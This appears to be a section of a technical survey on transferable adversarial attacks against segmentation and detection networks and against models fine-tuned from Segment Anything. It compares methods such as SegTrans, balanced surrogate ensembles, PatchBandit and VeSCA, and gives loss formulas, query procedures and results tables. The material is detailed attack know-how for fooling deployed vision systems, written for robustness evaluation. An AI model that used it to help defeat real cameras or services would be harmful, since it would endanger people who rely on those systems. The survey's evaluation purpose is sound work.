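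TranSegPGD transfers only slightly better than PGD. With a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps, PGD perturbations made on PSPNet with ResNet-50 reduced the score of the ResNet-101 version to 36.91, compared with 36.76 for SegPGD and 34.57 for TranSegPGD. Across the eight pairs of networks with backbones of different depth, TranSegPGD lowered the score by 1.3 to 3.3 points more than PGD. Adding momentum helped more, as MI-FGSM reduced the same ResNet-101 network's score to 29.71, and adding the pixel weights reduced it further to 26.42.

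The PGD results also provide further evidence on overfitting. The clean scores match those of Gu and colleagues to two decimals, so the two studies probably used the same trained networks. After 20 PGD steps on DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50, the ResNet-101 PSPNet scored 32.49 points, compared with 22.01 after five steps in the earlier study, so the extra steps greatly weakened transfer. With PSPNet as the surrogate, however, the scores were 36.91 and 37.06, so the extra steps did not measurably weaken transfer.

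### A comparison of recent attacks

*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these methods at a budget of 8/255. It also proposes an attack that hides most of the image from the surrogate. The attack divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a random rectangle in each and blacks out the rest, using five such versions at each step. This is meant to stop the perturbation from relying on context, because a segmentation network can use a visible motorcycle to recover the label of its rider. In the paper's tests, removing the background made the attack more effective, which fits this account.

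The table shows how many mIoU points each attack removed on average. It leaves out one victim, DeepLabv3+ on VOC, where the scores for dynamic scaling are identical to those for another attack, probably because of a copying error. The last column converts the study's measure of image quality into a typical change per pixel value, on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | Points of mIoU removed | Typical change |
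|---|---|---|
| PGD | 27.2 | 3.3 |
| TranSegPGD | 30.0 | 3.3 |
| Dynamic scaling | 36.0 | 3.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 39.0 | 6.3 |
| SegTrans | 48.5 | 7.6 |

All five attacks had the same nominal budget, but SegTrans used nearly all of it and PGD less than half. SegTrans and MI-FGSM may therefore owe part of their lead to larger perturbations. Among the three attacks with small perturbations, dynamic scaling did the most damage. It was also at a disadvantage, because Song and colleagues gave every attack the same settings, with a default of ten steps, and dynamic scaling improves over hundreds of steps. General distortion explains little of the damage, since Gaussian noise lowered the score by only 2.53 points in a related test.

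The same study provides a clean comparison of backbones. On VOC, SegTrans perturbations from an FCN with ResNet-50 removed 98% of the score of a PSPNet with ResNet-50. Perturbations from an FCN with ResNet-101 removed 87%, and those from an FCN with MobileNet removed 60%. Song and colleagues state that the choice of surrogate has little impact, which these results contradict. (The caption of that table describes its values as the mIoU that remained, but they reappear elsewhere in the paper as losses.)

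He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* that FGSM and PGD perturbations from DeepLabv3 failed on DeepLabv3+. To improve transfer, they suggest varying the input and stabilising the direction of the attack's steps. Dynamic scaling and the SegTrans masks vary the input, while momentum stabilises the step direction.

### Attacking features instead of labels

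Most of these attacks raise the loss on the surrogate's final labels. In *FSPGD*, Park, Park and Shin (2025) argue that this makes perturbations too uniform. A segmentation network computes similar features for separate objects of the same class, so an attack on the labels puts nearly the same pattern on both cars in the street photograph. Another network that resists the pattern on one car will probably resist it on the other.

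FSPGD therefore works on a middle layer and has two aims. One is to make the features at each position differ from their clean values, measured by cosine similarity. The other is to make positions that had similar features in the clean image differ from each other. If $L_{ex}$ stands for the first aim and $L_{in}$ for the second, step $t$ of $T$ maximises

$$\frac{t}{T}\,L_{ex}+\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)L_{in}$$

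so the attack begins by separating the two cars' features and ends by moving all features away from the clean image.

Park and colleagues report that FSPGD transfers better than SegPGD and CosPGD, which both attack the final labels, for convolutional and transformer networks alike. Only the first aim of FSPGD resembles the feature attacks that worked on detectors. Their evidence that similar features limit transfer is mainly a picture of one street scene. In it, other cars' features stay close to those of a reference car under the older attacks but move away under FSPGD.

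### Adversarially trained victims

Adversarial training protected segmentation networks well against dynamic scaling. Gu and colleagues tested adversarially trained versions of PSPNet and DeepLabv3, both with ResNet-50. On clean VOC images, these versions scored 73.46 and 71.42, five to seven points below the ordinary versions.

| Surrogate | Attack | Trained PSPNet | Trained DeepLabv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
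| None | – | 73.46 | 71.42 |
| FCN8s, VGG-16 | Fixed scale | 67.66 | 60.67 |
| FCN8s, VGG-16 | Dynamic scaling | 66.89 | 58.99 |
| PSPNet, R50 | Fixed scale | 65.70 | 59.48 |
| PSPNet, R50 | Dynamic scaling | 64.41 | 57.58 |

The trained PSPNet lost at most 12% of its score and the trained DeepLabv3 at most 19%. FCN8s perturbations made with dynamic scaling had cut the ordinary PSPNet's score by 84%. Dynamic scaling was still stronger than the fixed-scale attack, but by less than two points.

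Song and colleagues found that adversarial training gave much weaker protection. Their SegTrans perturbations lowered DeepLabv3+ networks that they had adversarially trained with FGSM and SegPGD to below 40 mIoU. The training method may matter as much as the attack. Testing both attacks on the same trained network would show which study is the better guide for developers.

### Transformer segmentation networks

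SegFormer and Segmenter are segmentation networks with transformer backbones. In the *TranSegPGD* tests, both resisted perturbations from a ResNet-50 PSPNet better than a ResNet-101 PSPNet did. The table shows the effect of MI-FGSM at 8/255.

| Victim | Backbone type | Dataset | Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, R101 | convolutional | VOC | 79.11 | 29.71 | 62% |
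| FCN, VGG | convolutional | VOC | 69.10 | 36.88 | 47% |
| SegFormer | transformer | VOC | 77.19 | 43.61 | 44% |
| Segmenter | transformer | VOC | 78.5 | 54.53 | 31% |
| PSPNet, R101 | convolutional | Cityscapes | 76.04 | 16.64 | 78% |
| BiSeNet | convolutional | Cityscapes | 75.16 | 41.39 | 45% |
| SegFormer | transformer | Cityscapes | 81.08 | 45.86 | 43% |

SegFormer lost about as much as FCN and BiSeNet, two convolutional networks that differ from the surrogate in other ways. SegFormer's advantage over the larger PSPNet may therefore be due more to its differences from the surrogate than to any strength of transformers. Segmenter did better than all the others, but one network on one dataset is weak evidence. The pixel weights of Jia and colleagues lowered the transformers' scores by only one or two points more. None of these tests used a transformer as the surrogate.

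Patch tests suggest that transformers would be better surrogates for each other than convolutional networks would. *SwitchPatch* (2025) transferred patches between two transformers, SegFormer and SETR, and the convolutional network DeepLabv3. Attacks succeeded in 47% to 60% of cases between the two transformers, depending on the scenario, and in 19% to 39% between either transformer and DeepLabv3, in both directions. These rates can't be compared with losses of mIoU because the patches are visible and designed for a particular goal, but the pattern matches the results for faint perturbations between convolutional networks.

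Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) ran the widest recent test of faint perturbations in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*. They tested transfer to eight convolutional networks, SegFormer and SETR on Cityscapes and on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes. Their attack, BMAT, learns a good starting perturbation instead of beginning from zero or noise. Meanwhile, it adjusts the surrogate's weights to resist the perturbation, so the perturbation can't depend on a weakness specific to the original weights. It restores the weights for each new batch of images and finishes with an ordinary iterative attack.

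Liu and colleagues report that their attack, BMAT, reduced mIoU by 46.4% on ADE20K and 43.7% on Cityscapes, apparently relative to existing attacks. Some of BMAT's advantage may come from its use of a second network, GCNet, to evaluate the starting perturbation, since most of the attacks it was compared with had only one surrogate. The ten target networks don't include Mask2Former.

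## Testing with several surrogates and a few queries

An evaluator who uses only one surrogate may seriously underestimate what an attacker could do. Cai and colleagues fooled a DETR model on 10.6% of images with targeted perturbations computed on a Faster R-CNN, and on 53.2% when they used five detectors as surrogates and adjusted the attack with five queries to the DETR model. Extra surrogates don't always help, though, since simply adding up the losses of two detectors worked less well than using one of them alone.

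An ensemble attack combines the losses of several surrogates to compute one perturbation within a single budget, whereas Xie and colleagues added together perturbations that had already been computed. A perturbation that fools several different models is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one model.

### Balancing the losses

For a targeted attack, the evaluator looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimises the weighted sum

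$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,\mathcal{L}_i\left(f_i(x+\delta),\,y^*\right)$$

where $f_i$ is one of $N$ surrogates, $\mathcal{L}_i$ its training loss, $\alpha_i$ its weight and $y^*$ the wrong output that the attacker wants. Equal weights work reasonably well for classifiers, which mostly share the cross-entropy loss. Detectors have different losses, and YOLOv3's is nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's in targeted attacks.

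Suppose YOLOv3's loss is 60 and Faster R-CNN's is 1. Cutting YOLOv3's loss by a tenth lowers the plain sum by 6, while eliminating Faster R-CNN's loss lowers it by only 1. PGD will therefore work almost entirely on YOLOv3. At a budget of 10/255, minimizing the plain sum fooled YOLOv3 on 91.5% of images but Faster R-CNN on only 27.9%, even though the attacker had full access to both.

Weight balancing divides the mean loss by each model's own loss:

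$$\alpha_i=\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_j}{\mathcal{L}_i}$$

The mean of the two losses, 60 for YOLOv3 and 1 for Faster R-CNN, is 30.5. Dividing this mean by each loss gives YOLOv3 a weight of about 0.51 and Faster R-CNN a weight of 30.5. Each weighted loss contributes 30.5 to the sum, so cutting either loss by a tenth lowers the sum by 3.05. With balancing, the attack fooled YOLOv3 on 85.7% of images and Faster R-CNN on 71.1%. Calculating the weights requires only the surrogates' losses, so it needs no queries to the victim.

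### Adjusting the weights with a few responses

Equal influence may not suit a particular victim, which might resemble Faster R-CNN more than YOLOv3. Cai and colleagues therefore use the victim's responses to tune the weights for each image:

1. Compute a perturbation with the balanced weights and submit the image to the victim.
2. Stop if the attack has succeeded.
3. Otherwise, raise or lower one surrogate's weight, compute a new perturbation and submit that image.
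4. Keep the value that gives the victim the lowest loss for the target output, then move on to the next surrogate's weight.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying all the surrogates' loss weights by the same positive number doesn't change the attack. With two surrogates, only the ratio of their weights needs tuning, and a few queries can cover much of the useful range. Success rates rose most in the first two steps and levelled off by ten queries.

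The attacker makes few queries, but each response must include confidence scores or similar detail so that the attacker can compare the victim's loss for two perturbations. If a service returns only boxes and labels, the attacker can't see that a "truck" score has risen from 0.1 to 0.3 when both scores are below the service's reporting threshold.

### Results on five detectors

The main ensemble was Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and Cai and colleagues later added FCOS, Grid R-CNN and SSD. The victims were RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor and DETR. They chose 500 images with two to six objects from each of VOC and COCO. In each image, they picked one object at random and a target class that the victim hadn't detected there. An attack succeeded if the victim predicted the target label for a box whose IoU with the original object was above 0.3.

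The table gives success rates in percent on VOC at a budget of 10/255.

| Surrogates | Balanced | Queries | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox | FreeAnchor | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN only | – | 0 | 31.3 | 31.2 | 29.8 | 40.4 | 10.6 |
| Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | no | 0 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 5.6 |
| Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | no | up to 5 | 24.3 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 31.0 | 15.4 |
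| Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | yes | 0 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 27.2 | 36.0 | 12.2 |
| Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 | yes | up to 5 | 53.2 | 56.6 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 29.0 |
| All five | yes | up to 5 | 68.9 | 70.2 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 53.2 |

Balancing and queries together raised the two-surrogate attack from an average of 10% to 49%. The 10% is a poor baseline for judging the ensemble, however, because Faster R-CNN alone reached 29%. Balancing without queries brought the pair to 28%, mainly recovering what the plain sum had lost. Adding YOLOv3 therefore brought no average gain until the attacker could also query the victim.

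Larger ensembles helped. With a limit of five queries, going from two surrogates to four raised the average from 49% to 66%, and adding a fifth raised it to 68%. The study doesn't give results for three or more detectors without queries, so it's unclear how much a larger ensemble helps an attacker who gets no response.

Part of the gain from queries may also come from having more attempts. The attack counts as a success if any submitted version works, so even random changes to the weights would give the attacker several chances. An evaluator could measure this effect by submitting the same number of perturbations generated with random weights. If they succeed almost as often, the victim's responses add little beyond showing when to stop.

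When the attack used both steps, its success rate was lower against DETR than against the other four victims at every budget. On VOC, the rate against DETR rose from 29.0% at 10/255 to 48.0% at 20/255 and 58.8% at 30/255, while the next lowest rates were 47.2%, 66.9% and 76.8%. Success rates were lower on COCO, and the rate against DETR was again the lowest.

A surrogate related to DETR narrowed the gap slightly. When Cai and colleagues replaced YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR at 20/255, the attack succeeded on DETR in 56.0% of images, up from 48.0%. The success rate on RetinaNet also rose eight points, so Deformable DETR may be a better surrogate in general.

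### Segmentation ensembles and shared backbones

Weight balancing matters less for segmentation because the surrogates all use cross-entropy and have losses of similar size. Cai and colleagues used up to six networks, FCN, UPerNet, PSANet, GCNet, ANN and EncNet, all with ResNet-50 backbones. The victims were PSPNet and DeepLabv3, each with a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101. At a budget of 8/255, the untargeted attack left these mIoU scores on Cityscapes:

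| Surrogates | Queries | PSPNet, R50 | PSPNet, R101 | DeepLabv3, R50 | DeepLabv3, R101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | 77.92 | 78.28 | 79.12 | 77.12 |
| FCN only | 0 | 2.68 | 6.92 | 5.16 | 10.13 |
| All six | 0 | 3.62 | 4.91 | 4.02 | 4.84 |
| All six | 20 | 0.90 | 1.55 | 0.94 | 1.09 |

After 20 queries, the victim models' mIoU fell to between 0.9% and 1.55%. But attacks using one surrogate had already reduced each clean score by at least 87%, so the ensemble could lower the scores only a little further.

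VOC is a harder test, and the results on it depend heavily on the backbone. With six ResNet-50 surrogates and 20 queries, the ResNet-50 PSPNet's score fell to 1.69, but the ResNet-101 version's fell only to 18.07. When the researchers gave the surrogates ResNet-101 backbones too, the ResNet-101 PSPNet's score fell to 4.04. Half of the victims in the main tests share the surrogates' backbone, so an evaluator should give more weight to the results on the other half.

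A better attack on one surrogate can also beat an ensemble. Dynamic scaling, which varies the image size during the attack, reduced the ResNet-101 PSPNet's score on VOC to 12.32 with a single ResNet-50 DeepLabv3 surrogate and no queries. The ensemble of six ResNet-50 surrogates did less damage, even with 20 queries. Cai and colleagues didn't combine the two methods.

The targeted test is harder. The attack tries to relabel the whole region of the class that covers the most pixels, such as "road", as a class to which the network assigns a very low probability there. The paper's introduction reports success on 69% to 95% of these pixels, but the highest rate in the detailed results is 92.9%. With five surrogates and 20 queries, the attack changed 89% and 93% of pixels to the target label on the ResNet-50 victims, and 69% and 70% on the ResNet-101 victims. Without queries, the ResNet-101 rates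 were only 16% and 24%.

Rates fell further when the victim's backbone was less similar to those of the surrogates. Cai and colleagues tested FCN and PSPNet, each with MobileNetV2 and ResNeSt backbones, and the same attack relabelled 30% to 60% of the pixels. Without queries, three of these four victims gave the target label to fewer than 9% of the pixels. Querying the victim therefore helps most when the attacker has no surrogate with a similar backbone.

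### One perturbation for both tasks

A robot may run a detector and a segmentation network on the same camera image. Cai and colleagues tested whether one perturbation could fool both, using RetinaNet and a ResNet-50 PSPNet as victims. Targeted perturbations computed on detectors rarely changed the segmentation network's labels to the target, and those computed on segmentation networks almost never succeeded against the detector.

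An ensemble of Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, FCN and UPerNet solved this problem. At 10/255, its attacks succeeded on 60% to 70% of images against the detector and 60% to 70% of pixels against the segmentation network, close to the rates for separate attacks. At 20/255, both rates exceeded 80%. A test with surrogates from only one task could therefore miss the risk to the other. The failures occurred when attacks aimed for chosen labels, so they don't contradict the 2019 finding that untargeted perturbations from a segmentation network greatly reduced a Faster R-CNN's performance.

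### Changing the surrounding objects

*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* uses the victim's responses to decide how many objects to change. Detectors use an object's surroundings to help identify it, so the attack can change other objects as well as the chosen one. To make a detector call a television a "sofa", for example, it also tries to make the detector report a potted plant, because sofas and potted plants often occur together. The attack first targets only the television. If the victim doesn't report a sofa, each new version adds one helper object, such as the potted plant, until the attack succeeds or has used five helpers.

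The victim model needs to return only boxes and labels, which the attacker uses only to decide when to stop. An attacker who submitted every version without seeing any output would be just as likely to succeed at least once, provided that failed attempts had no consequences.

The study includes a control in which the helpers have random labels and positions. On VOC at a budget of 10/255, with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates, the average success rate over six victims was 17.6% without helpers, 26.7% with random helpers and 29.2% with helpers chosen by context. Across both datasets and three budgets, random helpers provided between half and four fifths of the gain from context-chosen helpers. Much of the improvement therefore comes from perturbing more objects and trying several times rather than from choosing plausible combinations.

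The weighting of the surrogates' losses probably made this attack less effective. It gave Faster R-CNN's loss four times the weight of YOLOv3's, but balancing the two would have required a ratio of about 60. On the five victims that both studies tested, the context-aware attack averaged 27.2% at 10/255 using queries, while the balanced pair averaged 27.9% without them.

In the same tests, not all transformer detectors resisted targeted attacks. At 10/255 on VOC, the context-aware attack succeeded on Deformable DETR in 39.2% of images, compared with 20.2% for DETR. Deformable DETR was as easy to fool as FreeAnchor, the most vulnerable convolutional model tested.

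### Planning an attack without queries

Some defences flag an image as suspicious if the detector reports an unlikely combination of objects, such as a boat beside a stop sign. In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) try to get past such a check in a single attempt. Their attack also changes the labels of the other objects, so that every pair of labels in the output has occurred together in the training images.

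Several sets of labels usually pass this test, so the attacker has to choose among them. Before the attack, the researchers measured how often PGD could change each class into each other class on the surrogate. The attack uses the replacement labels with the highest success rates. This preparation takes a lot of computation because the attacker must repeat it for every surrogate and budget, but it needs nothing from the victim model.

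The table gives success rates averaged over RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox, with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10/255. An attack succeeds only if the detector outputs the target label and that output passes the check.

| Attack | Queries used for feedback | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0 | 15.7% |
| Planned labels | 0 | 26.3% |
| Context-aware, one helper at a time | up to 1 | 24.4% |
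| Context-aware, one helper at a time | up to 2 | 30.3% |
| Context-aware, one helper at a time | up to 5 | 40.7% |

At this budget, planning helped about as much as one extra query. Even at larger budgets, the step-by-step attack always moved ahead on the unseen detectors with its third query, so the paper's claim that planning outperforms up to three queries is too strong. The planned attack also assumes that the attacker knows which classes occur together in the victim's training data. If the victim uses different images or labels, some plans that look consistent to the attacker could fail the check.

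### Attacks that rely on queries alone

An attacker without a surrogate has no gradients and must learn from the victim's outputs, which usually takes far more queries. In an attack meant to hide objects, Cai and colleagues used five surrogates and 10 queries to lower the ATSS detector's mAP from 0.54 to zero. They quote 1,837 queries for the attack in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, which left an mAP of 0.04, and 3,500 for an older method, which left 0.20. The comparison doesn't use equal budgets, and they describe the perturbations from the query-only attacks as clearly visible.

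*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) introduces PatchBandit, an attack that uses a visible patch and the victim's confidence scores. In each round, it chooses a promising position, tries random variations of the patch, and shifts the pixels towards the variations that lower the score most. It enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. The attack succeeds if the confidence of the image's top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less.

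PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images against YOLOv5, 89.7% against Faster R-CNN and 59.1% against YOLOS, a transformer detector. The median patch covered 8.3% of the image for YOLOv5 and YOLOS, but only 0.9% for Faster R-CNN. MohajerAnsari and colleagues also printed a patch for a bottle and photographed it under four conditions. YOLOv5 misclassified the bottle in two of them, and in the other two it classified the bottle correctly but put the box in the wrong place.

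The paper gives conflicting query counts. The median for YOLOv5 is 49 in one place and 1,079 in another, and for Faster R-CNN it is 8 and 177. Each larger number is exactly 22 times the smaller one plus one, and the counts for a fixed-size patch follow the same rule, so the smaller numbers are probably counts of rounds, with 22 queries per round. If so, PatchBandit needs about a hundred times fewer queries than the earlier patch attack that used 110,000, not "over three orders of magnitude fewer" as claimed. The paper gives only one figure for YOLOS, 290, which might also be a number of rounds, equivalent to about 6,400 queries.

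BlackCAtt, the attack by Navaratnarajah and colleagues, covers parts of the image to find a small set of pixels enough to produce a detection, then perturbs only those pixels. One mode needs only the detector's boxes and labels. On YOLOv11, with a limit on the visible difference, its variants removed 28% to 33% of detections, compared with 10% for noise placed around the edge of the box. A stronger mode also uses confidence scores.

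BlackCAtt's search for the pixels takes about 2,125 queries per image, which the averages in the results exclude. Changing at most 0.5% of the image, its score-based mode removed YOLOv11's detection in 58.2% of images after an average of 133 further queries. Sparse-RS, an existing attack without the search, succeeded in 76.9% with an average of 432. Even if the attacker reuses the search to add or relabel objects, the averages for all three aims total about 2,500 queries for BlackCAtt, including the search, and 1,470 for Sparse-RS. BlackCAtt's advantage is that its changes are less visible.

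Most of these tests used images with only one detected object. The paper describes its results on images with several objects as similar, but the score-based mode removed only 16.0% of detections on those images, compared with 58.2% on images with one object. The attack was also less effective against RT-DETR, a real-time transformer detector, than against YOLOv11, with a removal rate of 17.4% on images with one object. A street scene with many objects could therefore be much harder to attack this way than the main results suggest.

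The table compares what each attack requires.

| Attack | Surrogates | What the victim must return | Queries per image | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced ensemble | 2 to 5 detectors | enough detail to compute a loss | up to 5 or 10 | chosen label |
| Context-aware plan | 2 detectors | boxes and labels | 2 to 6 | chosen label |
| Zero-query plan | 1 detector | nothing | 0 | chosen label that passes a context check |
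| PatchBandit | none | boxes and scores | median of about 180 (Faster R-CNN) or 1,080 (YOLOv5) | hide the top class with a visible patch |
| BlackCAtt, score-based | none | boxes, labels and scores | about 2,125, plus 133 on average | remove a detection |

### When an attacker can make a few queries

Few-query attacks are most realistic against online services that accept uploaded images and return labels with scores. Five similar uploads cost little and could pass for ordinary use, but a thousand nearly identical ones would be easier to notice. Cai, Rane and colleagues point out that an operator can monitor these queries and that many victim systems give an attacker no access.

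An attacker who can buy the product may be able to test it privately for as long as they like. But a finished product may show only its final decision, such as an alarm. The attacker could use that decision to know when to stop, as in the context-aware attack, but not to compare losses for two sets of weights.

A live camera is harder to attack with feedback because the scene keeps changing. The ensemble attack tunes its weights for one image, and by the time the victim model responds, the next frame needs a new perturbation. Computing a perturbation also takes 0.5 seconds with two detectors on the graphics card that Cai and colleagues used. The tuned weights might still work on later frames, but the study didn't test this. An evaluator could tune the weights on one set of images and measure success on another, with no further queries.

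For a system that accepts uploads, the evaluator should report the attack's success after zero, one and five queries, using only the outputs an outsider would see. For a system that gives no response, the zero-query result is the relevant one. The evaluator should measure it with both the strongest single surrogate and a balanced ensemble, because the ensemble isn't always stronger.

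## Testing models fine-tuned from Segment Anything

Segment Anything (SAM) is a public segmentation network that developers adapt to specialised tasks, such as outlining organs in medical scans or tracing roads in satellite images. An attacker can download SAM, compute perturbations on its image encoder and use them against adapted models without knowing how developers fine-tuned them. In the main tests, perturbations of up to 10/255 severely degraded the performance of most adapted models. It is less clear whether some ways of fine-tuning protect a model better than others, because the adapted models also differ in task and training data.

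### SAM's structure and its public encoder

SAM outlines whatever object the user indicates with a prompt, such as a click or a box, and gives it no class label. Its training set, SA-1B, contains 11 million images and 1.1 billion masks. The network has three parts:

- The **image encoder**, a vision transformer, turns the image into features.
- The **prompt encoder** turns the click or box into a vector.
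- The **mask decoder** combines the two and scores every pixel. Pixels that score above zero belong to the mask.

If a user clicks on the nearer car in the street photograph, the decoder should return a mask of that car. The image encoder doesn't receive the click, so a perturbation that corrupts the encoder's features can spoil the mask for any prompt.

Developers who adapt SAM usually fine-tune the image encoder and retrain the small prompt encoder and mask decoder from scratch. The evaluator then has the original SAM weights, but not the victim's final weights or the images used for fine-tuning. This is less access than in the attacks on frozen DINOv2 encoders, which used the victim's exact encoder, but more than in most transfer tests, which use an unrelated surrogate.

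Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, define the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_\tau\big(f_\tau(x),\,f_\tau(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta=A(f_s,x)$$

where $f_\tau$ is the adapted model, $\mathcal{L}_\tau$ the loss for its task, $f_s$ the public SAM and $A$ the attack procedure. The condition on the right means that the attacker may use only SAM and the image $x$. Someone attacking a medical model would therefore hold the scan to be perturbed, but not the hospital's training scans. Because the adapted decoder is new, the attack ignores masks and tries to move the encoder's features away from their clean values.

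### How fine-tuning changes the gradient

Xia and colleagues treat the encoder as a chain of $m$ modules. Fine-tuning turns each module $f_i$ into $f_i+h_i$, where the attacker doesn't know $h_i$. By the chain rule, the gradients that the attacker wants and the ones that SAM supplies differ by

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}(\nabla f_i+\nabla h_i)-\prod_{i=1}^{m}\nabla f_i\right)$$

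Suppose the encoder has two modules, with derivatives of 2 and 0.5 for some pixel. SAM's gradient is their product, 1. If fine-tuning adds −0.2 and −0.7 to these derivatives, the victim's gradient is 1.8 × −0.2, or −0.36. The sign has flipped, so a PGD step that raises SAM's loss lowers the victim's. The formula also evaluates both products at the victim's features, but a real attacker has only SAM's features, which is another reason the gradients differ.

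Their attack, UMI-GRAT, has two remedies. One is a "gradient robust" loss, which imitates the unknown changes with random noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GR}=\left\lVert d_m+\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}n_i\,d_i\right\rVert$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the perturbed and clean outputs of module $i$, and $n_i$ is Gaussian noise. An ordinary feature attack enlarges only $d_m$, the difference at the end of the encoder. Mixing in random amounts of the earlier differences discourages a perturbation that works only if every later module behaves exactly as it does in SAM.

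The other remedy is to start the attack from a better perturbation. Before seeing any target image, the attacker computes one universal perturbation from 20,000 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from SA-1B. This perturbation must disrupt SAM's encoder on most images by itself and become a strong attack after five more steps on a particular image. For each new image, the attacker first adjusts the perturbation with a single step that brings the image's average features closer to those of natural photographs.

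### Results on scans, shadows and camouflage

Xia and colleagues tested three models fine-tuned from Segment Anything. One finds organs in CT scans and was fine-tuned with LoRA. The other two, one for shadows and one for camouflaged objects, use adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into the encoder. Every attack ran for ten steps with a perturbation budget of 10/255.

For CT scans, the table gives the Dice score, which is twice the area that two masks share divided by the sum of their areas. For shadows, it gives the average of the error rates on shadow and non-shadow pixels, so a higher number means a stronger attack. For the three camouflage datasets, it gives a structural similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match. ILPD is an older attack on a middle layer, and PGN looks for perturbations whose neighbours also work.

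| Attack | CT scans, Dice (%) | Shadows, error (%) | COD10K | CAMO | CHAMELEON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.883 | 0.847 | 0.896 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 | 0.331 | 0.352 |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 4.40 | 0.366 | 0.310 | 0.327 |
| UMI-GRAT | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 | 0.329 | 0.332 |
| UMI-GRAT with PGN | 9.62 | 33.98 | 0.358 | 0.353 | 0.332 |

UMI-GRAT did far more damage than the older attacks to models that segment CT scans and shadows, but it had almost no advantage on models that segment camouflaged objects, where MI-FGSM already worked well. Most of the gain on CT scans came from the gradient robust loss. Adding it to MI-FGSM lowered the Dice score from 40.83 to 6.34, while adding only the universal starting point lowered it to 37.54.

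The shadow and camouflage models have the same adapter design, so the kind of fine-tuning can't explain why MI-FGSM transferred so differently to them. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Camouflage pictures are natural photographs like SAM's training images, and on them MI-FGSM moved the adapted encoder's features almost as far as SAM's own. On CT scans and shadows, it moved the adapted features much less. An evaluator who uses only MI-FGSM to test a model fine-tuned for images unlike SAM's training data could therefore conclude that the model is robust when the attack is just weak.

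The shadow results depend heavily on the test images. When the test was repeated on a subset of the images, the combined attack with PGN reached an error of 16.41%, about half the 33.98% in the main test. The standard deviation over five random seeds was only 0.79, so randomness in the attack is unlikely to explain the gap.

### VeSCA: searching for a region of perturbations

*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the Vertex-Refining Simplicial Complex Attack (VeSCA), which searches for a region of perturbations that disrupt the surrogate, rather than a single perturbation as most attacks do. The idea is that the perturbations that harm SAM overlap with those that harm models fine-tuned from it, so a point inside a broad harmful region is more likely to work on both.

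The region consists of simplices, which are triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional relatives. Each corner, or vertex, is a perturbed copy of the image, and any weighted average of the corners is also in the simplex. VeSCA uses four simplices with four vertices each:

1. Compute one perturbed image that moves SAM's features away from their clean values and towards the average features of 40 SA-1B photographs.
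2. Rotate and rearrange small patches of this image to obtain a first vertex for each of the other simplices.
3. Add the remaining vertices one at a time, each starting from the centre of the existing ones.
4. Draw a random point from the finished region and use it as the adversarial image.

In step 3, the attack raises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\in S}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)+\lambda\log V(S)$$

where $f$ is SAM's image encoder, $\mathcal{L}$ the distance between two sets of features, and $V(S)$ the volume of the simplex $S$. The first term keeps the whole simplex harmful and the second makes it large. VeSCA doesn't use SAM's decoder or anything from the victim.

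Qin and colleagues used five datasets and three categories of victim model: those with SAM's original encoder, those with adapters, and those with a fully fine-tuned encoder. Grounded SAM, which segments objects from a description, is in the first category. The shadow and camouflage models are in the second, and SAM-Road, which maps road networks from satellite images, is in the third. The last column compares VeSCA with the best older attack on each dataset.

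| Victim and dataset | Metric | Clean | UMI-GRAT | VeSCA | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow model, ISTD | error (%) | 1.01 | 11.96 | 13.23 | 10.6% |
| Camouflage model, CAMO | similarity | 0.847 | 0.335 | 0.316 | 4.5% |
| Camouflage model, CHAMELEON | similarity | 0.896 | 0.322 | 0.317 | 1.6% |
| SAM-Road, CityScale | recall (%) | 67.9 | 23.0 | 20.0 | 12.7% |
| Grounded SAM, SegInW | mAP | 51.3 | 32.8 | 28.9 | 10.3% |

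The 12.7% improvement that the abstract reports across the victims and datasets is the largest single gain, not an average. It is the relative difference between SAM-Road's recall under UMI-GRAT (23.0) and under VeSCA (20.0). UMI-GRAT reduced recall by 66% from the clean score, and VeSCA reduced it by 70%.

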